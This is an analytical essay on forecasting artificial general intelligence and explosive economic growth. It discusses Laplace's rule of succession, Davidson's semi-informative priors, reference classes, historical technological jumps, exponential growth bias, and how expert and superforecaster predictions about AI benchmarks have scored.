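The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace took a better approach by asking how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. The same reasoning applies to an event that has not happened in any trial so far.

Suppose each trial succeeds with the same unknown probability *q*, and that before the first trial every value of *q* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − q)^n, so values of *q* that make those failures likely gain weight. The average value of *q* is then

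∫ q (1 − q)^n dq / ∫ (1 − q)^n dq = 1 / (n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This is the chance of success in the next trial. The chance that the next *m* trials all fail is

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

People usually date the start of AI research to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. By 2026 the field had gone 70 years without producing *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person at no greater cost. If each year is a trial, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1 − 71/81, or about 12%, that AGI will arrive in the next ten years. The same arithmetic works for any event that hasn't happened yet, including explosive growth, which is distinct from AGI.

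The rule gives very ambitious projects far too high a chance of success when they begin. In 1956, before the first trial, *n* was zero, so the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. With months as trials, the ten-year chance would have been 99%. The same fault makes the 12% somewhat too high.

### Assuming a harder problem

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, replaced the 50% with a more realistic chance *p* for the first trial. In the simplest version, the initial weight on each value of *q* is proportional to (1 − q)^(1/p − 2), which favours small values. After *n* failures, the chance of success in the next trial is

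1 / (n + 1/p).

Laplace's rule is the special case in which *p* is 1/2. The table shows what different choices of *p* imply after 70 years without success.

| Chance assumed for the first year | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/72 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,070 | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure cut the yearly chance of success under Laplace's rule from 1/2 to 1/72. The same failures lower a starting estimate of 1/300 only to 1/370, because someone who started there never expected success so soon. A very low forecast therefore has to come from a belief that the problem would probably take centuries, and can't rest mainly on the fact that AI researchers have failed so far.

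Davidson looked for a reasonable *p* in four reference classes. He listed 11 ambitious scientific and technological efforts that eventually succeeded, with a median time of 75 years, and allowed for the failures that such a list leaves out. This suggested a *p* of about 1/300. He put *p* below 1/130 because developments that transform work and society as AGI might are so rare. Scientists and engineers are also trying to build many other transformative technologies. Assuming ten of these and fewer than one success every 20 years, he put *p* below 1/100. Finally, mathematicians solve about one in 170 notable open conjectures each year.

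The mathematical data are the best of the four, but Davidson considered them the least relevant, because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. He favoured a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 and said that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that the model treats AGI development as a series of trials that each either succeed or fail. A reader on LessWrong objected that there is no clear "first trial", and that nobody can sensibly give it a probability. The objection is partly persuasive. The model also treats the first year as the most likely to succeed, when in a real project it is the least likely.

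Davidson tested how much this matters by assuming that AGI requires several independent achievements, which makes success very unlikely in the early years and more likely later. With *p* at 1/300, the simple model gave a 4.2% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. With the chance of success within the first century held fixed, requiring two achievements raised this to 5.4%, and requiring 100 raised it to 6.9%. The unrealistic first year therefore matters less than the choice of *p*.

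### Counting work instead of years

A year is a poor unit when the amount of work done in a year keeps growing. Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in all the research done so far. He took 4.3% a year as typical growth for a research field, while the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11%. At these rates, AI research fits about two and a half typical years into each calendar year. Seventy years of work then count as 174 typical years, and the next ten count as 25. With *p* at 1/300, the chance of success in the next ten years is

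25 / (300 + 174 + 25 − 1) ≈ 5%,

about twice the answer from counting calendar years.

Davidson made a similar calculation for computation, with a trial for each 1% increase in the largest training run. He estimated that computation grew by nearly 18 orders of magnitude, or 59 doublings, between one dollar's worth in 1956 and GPT-3 in 2020. If five doublings of computation are worth one doubling of research, this growth counts as about 193 typical years. In his cautious case, the largest run would cost $100 million by 2036 and computing would become a hundred times cheaper, giving 11 more doublings and a 7% chance of AGI. If spending rose to $100 billion instead, the chance would be 13%.

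The largest training runs soon outgrew the cautious case. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. If the largest runs grew 3.6-fold a year, as in the newer data on Cotra's forecast, the increase that Davidson had spread over 16 years took about six. Those extra trials count as failures, but fast growth also adds future trials. If the same pace lasted another ten years, the model would give a chance of about 10% by 2036. The same 70 years of failure and the same *p* give 2.6%, 5% or 10%, depending on the unit.

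Davidson's own central estimates in 2021 for AGI by 2036 were 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted research and 15% when he counted computation. The computation estimate was so high partly because he gave half the weight to calculations that start the count much later than 1956, including one that starts when the largest training run first used as much computation as a brain performs in two weeks. When he combined the three methods and gave some weight to the possibility that AGI can't be built at all, he got 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

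He described these as reasonable beliefs for someone isolated since 1956 who had learned only how much research and computation had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI. The model's result is the same whether the world's best program can barely play draughts or can write working software. Anyone who knows what current systems can do has evidence that the calculation leaves out, and should revise the estimate to reflect it.

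### Which class does the future belong to?

Choosing between years, researchers and computers is an example of the *reference class problem*. We can classify the same event in many ways, and its probability may change with the classification.

Two forecasters might use different periods to estimate the chance that world output will soon grow by 30% in a year. The first uses the years since 1900, when growth averaged about 3%, with a standard deviation of roughly two percentage points. If yearly growth followed a bell curve, 30% would be more than 13 standard deviations above the average, with a probability below 10^-40. The second uses the last ten thousand years, during which the doubling time of output fell from about 900 years to about 15, according to Hanson's figures. Growth of 30% a year means a doubling time of 2.6 years, which would be a much smaller speed-up than the one that has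 already happened.

Next year will be both a year since 1900 and a year since the start of farming, so neither forecaster has misclassified it. But the first is wrong to assume a bell curve, because 125 years of data provide little evidence about such extreme values. Laplace's rule applied to the same 125 years gives a 7% chance of at least one year of 30% growth in the next ten. That is probably too high, but it shows that the first forecaster's near-certainty came from the bell curve, not the data.

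Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that versions of the reference class problem arise for all the main interpretations of probability, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. Philosophers have often treated it as a difficulty for people who define probability as a frequency. A forecaster who calls a probability a personal judgment still faces the problem, because the judgment depends on which similarities seem relevant.

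*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) makes a more hopeful argument about large numbers of predictions. An insurer, for instance, can group drivers by age, car or town and see which grouping best predicts next year's accidents. This doesn't settle the right probability for any one driver, and the world economy is only one case.

A better unit sometimes reduces the disagreement. If every year since 5000 BC counts as a failure to build AGI, because people have been trying to automate their work since then, Davidson's estimate for 2036 falls from 8.9% to 0.22%, with *p* at 1/100. But an ancient year saw far less technological progress than a recent one. When Davidson weighted the years by progress in the leading countries, the whole period before 1956 counted as only 139 modern years, and the estimate rose to 5%. Weighting helps here because both sides can agree that progress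 is what matters. The two growth forecasters disagree about whether the causes that kept growth near 3% will continue, and no choice of unit can settle that.

### How often technologies jump

Technology offers larger reference classes than world history does. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) counted how often a measure of performance jumped far ahead of its trend. The researchers gathered suggestions of inventions that might have caused a jump, then chose measures with usable data, which gave them 38 trends.

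They measured each jump in years of ordinary progress. Suppose a machine's output had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600. Five years later, a new machine produced 800. The extra 200 units equaled 100 years of progress at the old rate, and since five years had passed, the jump was 95 years.

Twenty of the 38 trends contained a jump of at least ten years, and 15 contained one of at least a hundred. In many cases, though, the earlier trend was so noisy or short that the jump may not have meant much. Only 12 trends, or 32%, had a jump of a century or more that clearly broke an established pattern. Ten events caused these jumps.

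| Event | Measure | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
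| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy by weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) gives an average rate of about one large, clear jump per thousand years in each trend, or a 1% chance per decade. But these jumps accounted for 14% of all progress in an average trend. If AI now makes as much progress in ten years as an older technology made in several centuries, the rate per year probably underestimates the chance of a jump in AI.

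The researchers deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat their rate as a loose upper limit for similar trends in general. In their sample, 12 trends had a large, clear jump and 26 didn't, a share of about 32%. If trends with such a jump were ten times as likely to be included as trends without one, the ratio in the wider population would be 12 to 260, a share of about 4%. The real size of this selection effect is unknown. The researchers also checked only a short period for some trends and may have missed jumps outside it, which would make their rate too low.

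Whether something counts as a jump also depends on what is measured and which past trend it is compared with. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy for their weight than earlier explosives, but didn't clearly make explosions cheaper. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a steady exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if we think ship size was already accelerating. Jumps were most common in single features of products, such as size, which buyers may not care much about; the *Great Eastern* lost money for years.

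Only two of the 38 trends, chess programs and image recognition, concerned AI, which is too few to say much about AI. Neither had a jump of even ten years. The most relevant result for economic growth may be that 15 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace presents this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden improvement is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old trend.

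### Tested concepts and new causes

In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about AI for several weeks on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they then shared. They disagreed about which kinds of reasoning to trust when nobody has seen the event before. Neither thought very fast growth was absurd, and Hanson had derived it from his growth modes.

Hanson preferred abstractions that have already worked elsewhere. Economists have used concepts such as capital, labour and diminishing returns in thousands of studies, so they know something about when these concepts fail. Nobody can tell whether a new concept is any good if it applies only to AI, and it's easy to invent one that makes AI look unlike anything before it. Hanson advised testing ideas on things close at hand, where we can check the results, and then using the successful ones for the distant future.

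Yudkowsky agreed that the outside view does well when the same causes produce case after case. He didn't think AI fit this pattern, because human brains, which had hardly changed, had designed all earlier technology. For cases like AI he defended a *weak inside view*, which means reasoning about causes to reach rough conclusions without claiming to know exact dates or speeds.

Suppose that computer chips double in speed every two years because engineers need two years to design the next generation. If programs running on those chips took over the design work, the next doubling might take one year and the one after that six months. A forecast based on an accurate record of past doublings would then be wrong. The weak inside view supports the claim that progress would speed up, but not that each step would take half as long, because factories and experiments might not get any faster.

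A forecaster can use both approaches by breaking the causal story into parts and looking up the record of each. Nobody has seen AI run the whole chip industry, but companies have built hundreds of chip factories, and we know how long that took. Hanson's demand for tested concepts is reasonable for these parts but too strict for the way they combine, since any truly new system would fail it.

Yudkowsky later suggested a test for bad reference classes. If the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from each other, the argument is only an analogy and shouldn't be given the credibility of the outside view. By this standard, last year's Christmas shopping is a good guide to this year's, while farming and industry are a poor guide to AI. A reader replied that the difference is only a matter of degree, because this year is never a random draw from past years either.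 That seems right, but the test is still useful because some cases are much further from their class than others.

### What people mean by the outside view

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on the study of technological jumps, proposed that people stop using the term "outside view". The term originally meant forecasting from a reference class. He had since heard people use it for extending a trend, averaging several models, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses still involved a reference class. People had called Cotra's forecast from biological anchors both an "outside view" and an "inside view".

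Kokotajlo complained that experiments had shown the value of reference classes in some situations, and people then claimed the same authority for their intuitions. Someone who says "on the outside view, this is unlikely" may have data or may only find the idea weird. He didn't object to any method on his list, as long as people named the one they were using.

One reader thought banning the term "outside view" was unnecessary. In that reader's experience, people usually made clear which method they meant, and the mistake was to speak of "the" outside view as though there were only one. The reader also believed that most intellectuals still pay too little attention to past cases. The objection is compatible with Kokotajlo's main point, because a forecaster who says "an outside view" has to explain which one.

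### Who has to prove what

People who find fast change implausible often say that its supporters carry the burden of proof. Holden Karnofsky examined this claim on Cold Takes in 2021. One version is that humans have existed for about 3,000 centuries, so the chance that ours is the most important one should start at no more than one in 3,000.

Karnofsky answered that we already know this century is unusual. If output grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would reach about 3 × 10^70 times its present size, which is more than the number of atoms in our galaxy. Growth like today's can therefore last perhaps 80 more centuries at most, and it has lasted only two or three so far. If the most important century falls within this period of growth, the prior probability that it is ours is closer to one in 85.

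The same calculation affects what we should treat as the default. Over thousands of years, steady growth has to give way to stagnation, collapse or something stranger, even though it feels normal because nobody alive has known anything else. Karnofsky concluded, partly from Davidson's estimates, that a forecast of transformative AI within this century doesn't need extraordinary evidence. His conclusion is reasonable for the century as a whole, but it gives little support to a forecast for the next few years, because steady growth could easily last several more generations.

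### Weighing a base rate against a causal argument

Bayes' rule replaces the question of who carries the burden with a question about how much evidence is enough. It says that

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true / chance of seeing it if the claim is false).

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose we start with a 2.6% chance of an event within ten years, or odds of 10 to 369. We then see evidence that is ten times as likely if the event will happen in that time as if it won't. The odds rise to 100 to 369, and the probability to 21%. The table repeats this calculation for other starting probabilities.

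| Starting probability | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 30% | 58% | 93% |
| 5.6% | 15% | 37% | 86% |
| 2.6% | 8% | 21% | 73% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 9% |

Strong evidence can thus overcome any of these base rates, but a likelihood ratio of three still leaves the event unlikely under most of them. No realistic evidence could overcome a starting probability of 10^-40, which is another reason to distrust a method that produces such numbers from a century of data.

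A persuasive argument usually raises the odds less than its supporters think, because people can also construct persuasive arguments for things that never happen. If 80% of true forecasts of some kind and 40% of false ones come with an argument this good, hearing the argument only doubles the odds, so a starting probability of 2.6% becomes about 5%. A causal theory raises the odds more if it has made successful predictions that would probably have failed if the theory were wrong.

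We also have to avoid using the same evidence twice. The 10% estimate that comes from counting computation already includes the rapid growth of training runs, so that growth isn't a reason to raise the estimate again. But a sound calculation can rule something out whatever the base rate. For example, a robot would need far more sunlight than it could collect to double every second, so the likelihood ratio for that claim is zero.

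The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic shows how a causal argument can outweigh a long record. For about 80 years, ships had made the fastest crossings, each record only slightly better than the last. Laplace's rule would have given a large jump about a one in 82 chance in 1919. But the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 50 kilometres an hour, which the fastest liners didn't average until about 1909. Aircraft speeds then rose faster than those of ships, but aircraft couldn't fly far enough to cross the ocean. In spring 1919, several teams were preparing long-range aircraft to compete for a newspaper's cash prize. If such preparations were 200 times as likely in a year with a successful flight as in a year without one, they raised the probability of success to about 71%. John Alcock and Arthur Brown landed in Ireland that June, after crossing at about four times the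 speed of the fastest liner.

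## Judgments of what seems possible, and how they have scored

Many people who doubt forecasts of very fast growth have never calculated a base rate. Such forecasts seem too strange to them to take seriously, as they did to Wiblin when he interviewed Shulman. These reactions are quick and often right, but they come from living in a world where output takes decades to double. People would probably react the same way whether or not faster growth was possible.

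### The absurdity heuristic

In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky named this mental shortcut and suggested that people judge an event less probable the less it resembles what they think of as typical. An egg that unscrambles itself, water that flows uphill and a machine that thinks all seem absurd. The shortcut works well for the egg and the water, but it also leads people to dismiss the machine without considering how the machine works.

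Yudkowsky described three situations in which the shortcut misleads people. The first is when they know a law that should override their first impression. Most things fall when released, but anyone who can compare the weight of a helium balloon with that of the air it displaces should expect the balloon to rise. The second is when statistics or other abstract evidence contradicts what seems natural. The third is when the conditions that made things typical change, as they usually do over 50 years. Yudkowsky added that none of the twentieth century's surprises violated conservation of energy, which physicists had known since about 1850. A conflict with that law is therefore a much better reason to reject a forecast than strangeness is.

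LessWrong's entry *Absurdity heuristic* notes that people can sometimes work out a minimum for what future technology will be able to do, and so prove that something absurd-sounding is possible. Binder's design for a solar grid is an argument of this kind, but it isn't yet a proof because parts of it are untested.

Nobody has time to investigate every strange claim, so everyone dismisses some because they sound absurd. Scott Alexander had made fun of The Line, a city that Saudi Arabia planned as a mirrored building 170 kilometres long and 500 metres high. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, he asked how this differed from rejecting evolution because monkeys obviously can't turn into humans. He didn't like the answer that we can stop thinking wherever we like and wait for other people to challenge us. Although no law of physics ruled out The Line, his first impression was a good guide. In 2024,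 Bloomberg reported that officials expected to complete only 2.4 kilometres by 2030.

### Underestimating exponential growth

Fast growth also seems strange because people are bad at extrapolating exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people five yearly values of a pollution index and asked what it would be five years later if nothing stopped the growth. One series was 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the right answer is about 22,000. Ninety per cent of participants gave less than half of that.

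If a quantity is really multiplied by e^b every year, the answers fit a model in which people multiply it by

α × e^(βb)

instead. Someone with perfect intuition would have an α and a β of 1. According to Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, most people's β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the pollution example *b* is 1. With an α of 1 and a β of 0.20, a person would multiply 148 by 1.22 a year and arrive at 402, less than 2% of the right answer. A longer series doesn't help, as the title of *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* points suggests.

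People judge growth better when the numbers are inverted, so that a rising crime rate, for example, becomes a falling average time between crimes. When Timmers and Wagenaar gave falling series to 35 students, the median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the students who predicted future values got them about right. Students did better still if asked when the series would reach a certain level. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reported a similar result during the coronavirus pandemic. People underestimated growth less when they saw doubling times instead of growth rates, and the bias disappeared when they judged how much time a protective measure would gain instead of how many cases it would prevent.

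People make the same mistake about growth that has already happened. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* asked participants in March 2020 to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. Their estimates rose in nearly a straight line, so they were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. On average, participants underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

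Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, looked for effects on people's money. As Levy and Tasoff (2015), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, explain, the data came from American household surveys in 1977 and 1983. The interviewers asked what people would expect to repay in total if they bought something for $1,000 in 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Suppose someone answered $1,200. It is tempting to say 20%, but the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. The monthly rate *i* has to satisfy

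1,000 = 100/(1 + i) + 100/(1 + i)² + … + 100/(1 + i)^12,

which gives 2.9% a month, or 35% a year. People systematically gave rates that were too low. Stango and Zinman found that households with a larger bias borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar households.

In these experiments, the growth had already happened or the researchers told people to assume it would continue. A forecaster also has to judge whether growth will continue. Someone with no idea how large 30 doublings are might still correctly guess that growth will stop long before then, because industry would run short of copper.

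### Failures of nerve and of imagination

Even experts who can do the arithmetic have called things impossible that soon happened. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke offered two explanations in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In a *failure of nerve*, the expert has all the relevant facts but refuses to accept the conclusion they support. Clarke counted Newcomb's articles on flight as an example. In a *failure of imagination*, the expert reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for the most important fact, which is still undiscovered. Clarke also proposed a rule that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says something is impossible.

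One of his examples of a failure of imagination came from Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus. At a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933, Rutherford said that anyone who expected to get power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine".

He had good reasons. The year before, his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, far more than the proton had carried. But nuclei are tiny and repel protons, so only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. If each proton carried half a million electronvolts, accelerating a hundred million of them would take about three million times as much energy as the one split would release.

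The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in London and soon thought of a way round the problem. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, then one reaction would cause two, those would cause four, and so on. After 81 generations the total would be

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^80 ≈ 2.4 × 10^24,

which is nearly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. Nobody would have to accelerate anything after the first neutron.

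But Szilard knew of no such element, and one of his first guesses, beryllium, was wrong. In December 1938, the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that uranium nuclei split when they absorb neutrons. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942.

Rutherford was right about firing protons at nuclei, but like Newcomb, he wrongly generalized from the methods he had considered to all possible methods. Szilard's hopes weren't well founded in 1933 either. If a splitting uranium nucleus had released fewer than one neutron on average, uranium could not have sustained a chain reaction, and Rutherford's remark might now seem sensible.

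### What physics allowed and nobody delivered

Even if Clarke's rule is correct, a scientist who rightly calls something possible may not know when it will happen. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. The Sun runs on fusion, so this was certainly possible. Seventy years later, there is still no fusion power station. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules out of a fusion target after its lasers had delivered 2.05, the first time a laboratory had gained energy in this sense. But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

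The Sun is also a less useful existence proof for fusion power than it seems. Its core produces only about 280 watts per cubic metre, roughly as much as a compost heap, and its own gravity holds it together. A fusion power station would need thousands of times more power per cubic metre and, in the usual designs, a temperature about ten times as high. It would also have to confine its fuel with magnets or lasers instead of gravity.

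Supporters of fusion can reasonably blame some of the delay on money. American planners wrote in 1976 that a demonstration reactor might run by about 1990 with the largest useful budget, but that flat funding might never produce one. Budgets later fell below the flat level. On this view, Bhabha may have been wrong about government funding more than about engineering, but anyone who gives a date for a technology is also forecasting what people will spend on it.

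The second example is closer to the industrial explosion. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed *assemblers*, molecular machines that would build things by holding reactive molecules in the right positions. They could also build more assemblers, and would be much like the tiny replicators that Davidson and Hadshar expect near the end of an industrial explosion.

The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, attacked the idea of assemblers in Scientific American in 2001. He agreed that they would be very fast if they worked. One assembler placing a billion atoms a second would take 19 million years to place 6 × 10^23 atoms, which might weigh about 30 grams. But if it was made of a billion atoms and could copy itself every second, there would be about 10^18 assemblers after a minute, or 60 doublings. Together they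 would place the same number of atoms in less than a millisecond.

Smalley gave two reasons why assemblers could not work. When two atoms bond, the atoms around them move too, so a machine would need many fingers to control them all. The fingers would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit around a reaction about a nanometre across. They would also be too sticky, because atoms would bond to them and not come off at the right moment.

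Drexler answered in a debate that Chemical & Engineering News published in December 2003. He said he had never proposed fingers for individual atoms, and that a machine could hold one end of a reactive molecule and press the other against the right spot. Ribosomes and enzymes build molecules without such fingers, so he argued that the objection couldn't be right in general. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon crystals, and that pushing two molecules together seldom produces the reaction you want. Drexler wanted his machines to work without water, so ribosomes were an existence proof only for a different kind of machine.

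Smalley's objection about sticky fingers was too strong. In 2003 Japanese researchers used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, though that is still very far from a factory. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict which reactions molecular assemblers could perform, or how fast and accurately they would work. That seems a fairer judgment than either side's confident one. Forty years after Drexler's book, there are no general-purpose assemblers, and we can't tell from either man's argument when there might be.

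### The sceptics nobody quotes

Writers on technology keep quoting Newcomb and Rutherford because they were wrong, and much less often quote scientists who correctly said that something wouldn't work. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences decided to stop examining designs for perpetual-motion machines, and no inventor has proved it wrong. In 1989 many physicists doubted the chemists who claimed to have produced fusion in a jar at room temperature, and other laboratories failed to reproduce the result reliably.

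A list of technologies that experts wrongly dismissed doesn't show how often the experts were wrong, unless you also know how many technologies they dismissed. Suppose that 20 of the technologies they dismissed later worked. If they had dismissed 200 in total, they would have been right nine times out of ten, but if they had dismissed only 25, they would have been right just one time in five.

A fair count of the forecasts that came true starts from a list written before the results were known. In 1967 the forecasters Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel judge the list and published the results in 2002. Fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. This is one list by two optimists, but it suggests that a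 good record of forecasting computers may not carry over to factories and power stations.

### The 2022 tournament

More recent forecasters have given probabilities, which are easier to score. In 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity and related developments in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. Others were *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reviews the first 38 of the 172 questions to have known answers. The table gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to what happened in AI.

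| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, multiplying each column would give the probability of all four as about one in 500 for the experts and one in 32,000 for the superforecasters, a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour. The experts did better, but the same improvements in language models raised all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones.

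Both groups instead overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The superforecasters also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million tonnes. So people don't always underestimate technology, even though exponential growth bias alone might lead us to expect that they would. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen and carbon capture.

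Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much better than a typical individual forecast. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

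This supports using trends for ordinary questions over two or three years, but it's less helpful for explosive growth. As the institute points out, the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who always predicts no change will score well in every period without a sudden acceleration, but will miss one if it comes.

### Experts who expected too little

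The institute now also runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, other experts and superforecasters. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of its forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies say about superintelligence. But the experts differ so widely that their median forecast doesn't represent a consensus. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

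In late 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress on AI benchmarks.

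A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. At the time of the survey, the best four models had each solved one problem and had solved three between them, so GPT-5.2 raised the number solved by at least one model from three to five. The experts' forecast was certainly too low, but 14% of 15 problems is about two, so their five-year error about the date amounts to a difference of three problems.

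The panel has since raised its forecast of AI's importance somewhat. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. A typical technology of the decade, such as the credit card, is rated 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average expected rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters who had answered both times. Nobody can check the accuracy of these forecasts until 2040.

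### Forecasts that were too fast

People who expect AI to change the world soon have made forecasts too. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027. In early 2026 its authors graded their predictions for 2025. Most of the events they had described were on schedule, but the quantities they could measure had advanced at only about 65% of the predicted pace. If that continued, the 23 months from publication to the programming milestone would become

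23 / 0.65 ≈ 35 months,

which would move it to March 2028. The scenario had been faster than its authors' own median forecasts even when they published it, and one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, was giving a date of around 2030 for AGI by late 2025.

One of the missed predictions was a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The best system had reached only 80.9% by the end of the year. Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of the shortfall. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59% of them had tests that could reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so a programmer who solved all 500 correctly might score only 84%.

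Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, who overestimated some results and underestimated others. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the group was much more optimistic about AI than most experts. The table compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025.

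| Measure | At the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, expert baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
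| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters generally predicted test scores well. They did worse on Cybench, partly because many of them thought companies would avoid publishing high scores. Those who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. People can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about whether those scores will soon lead to machines that can replace workers.

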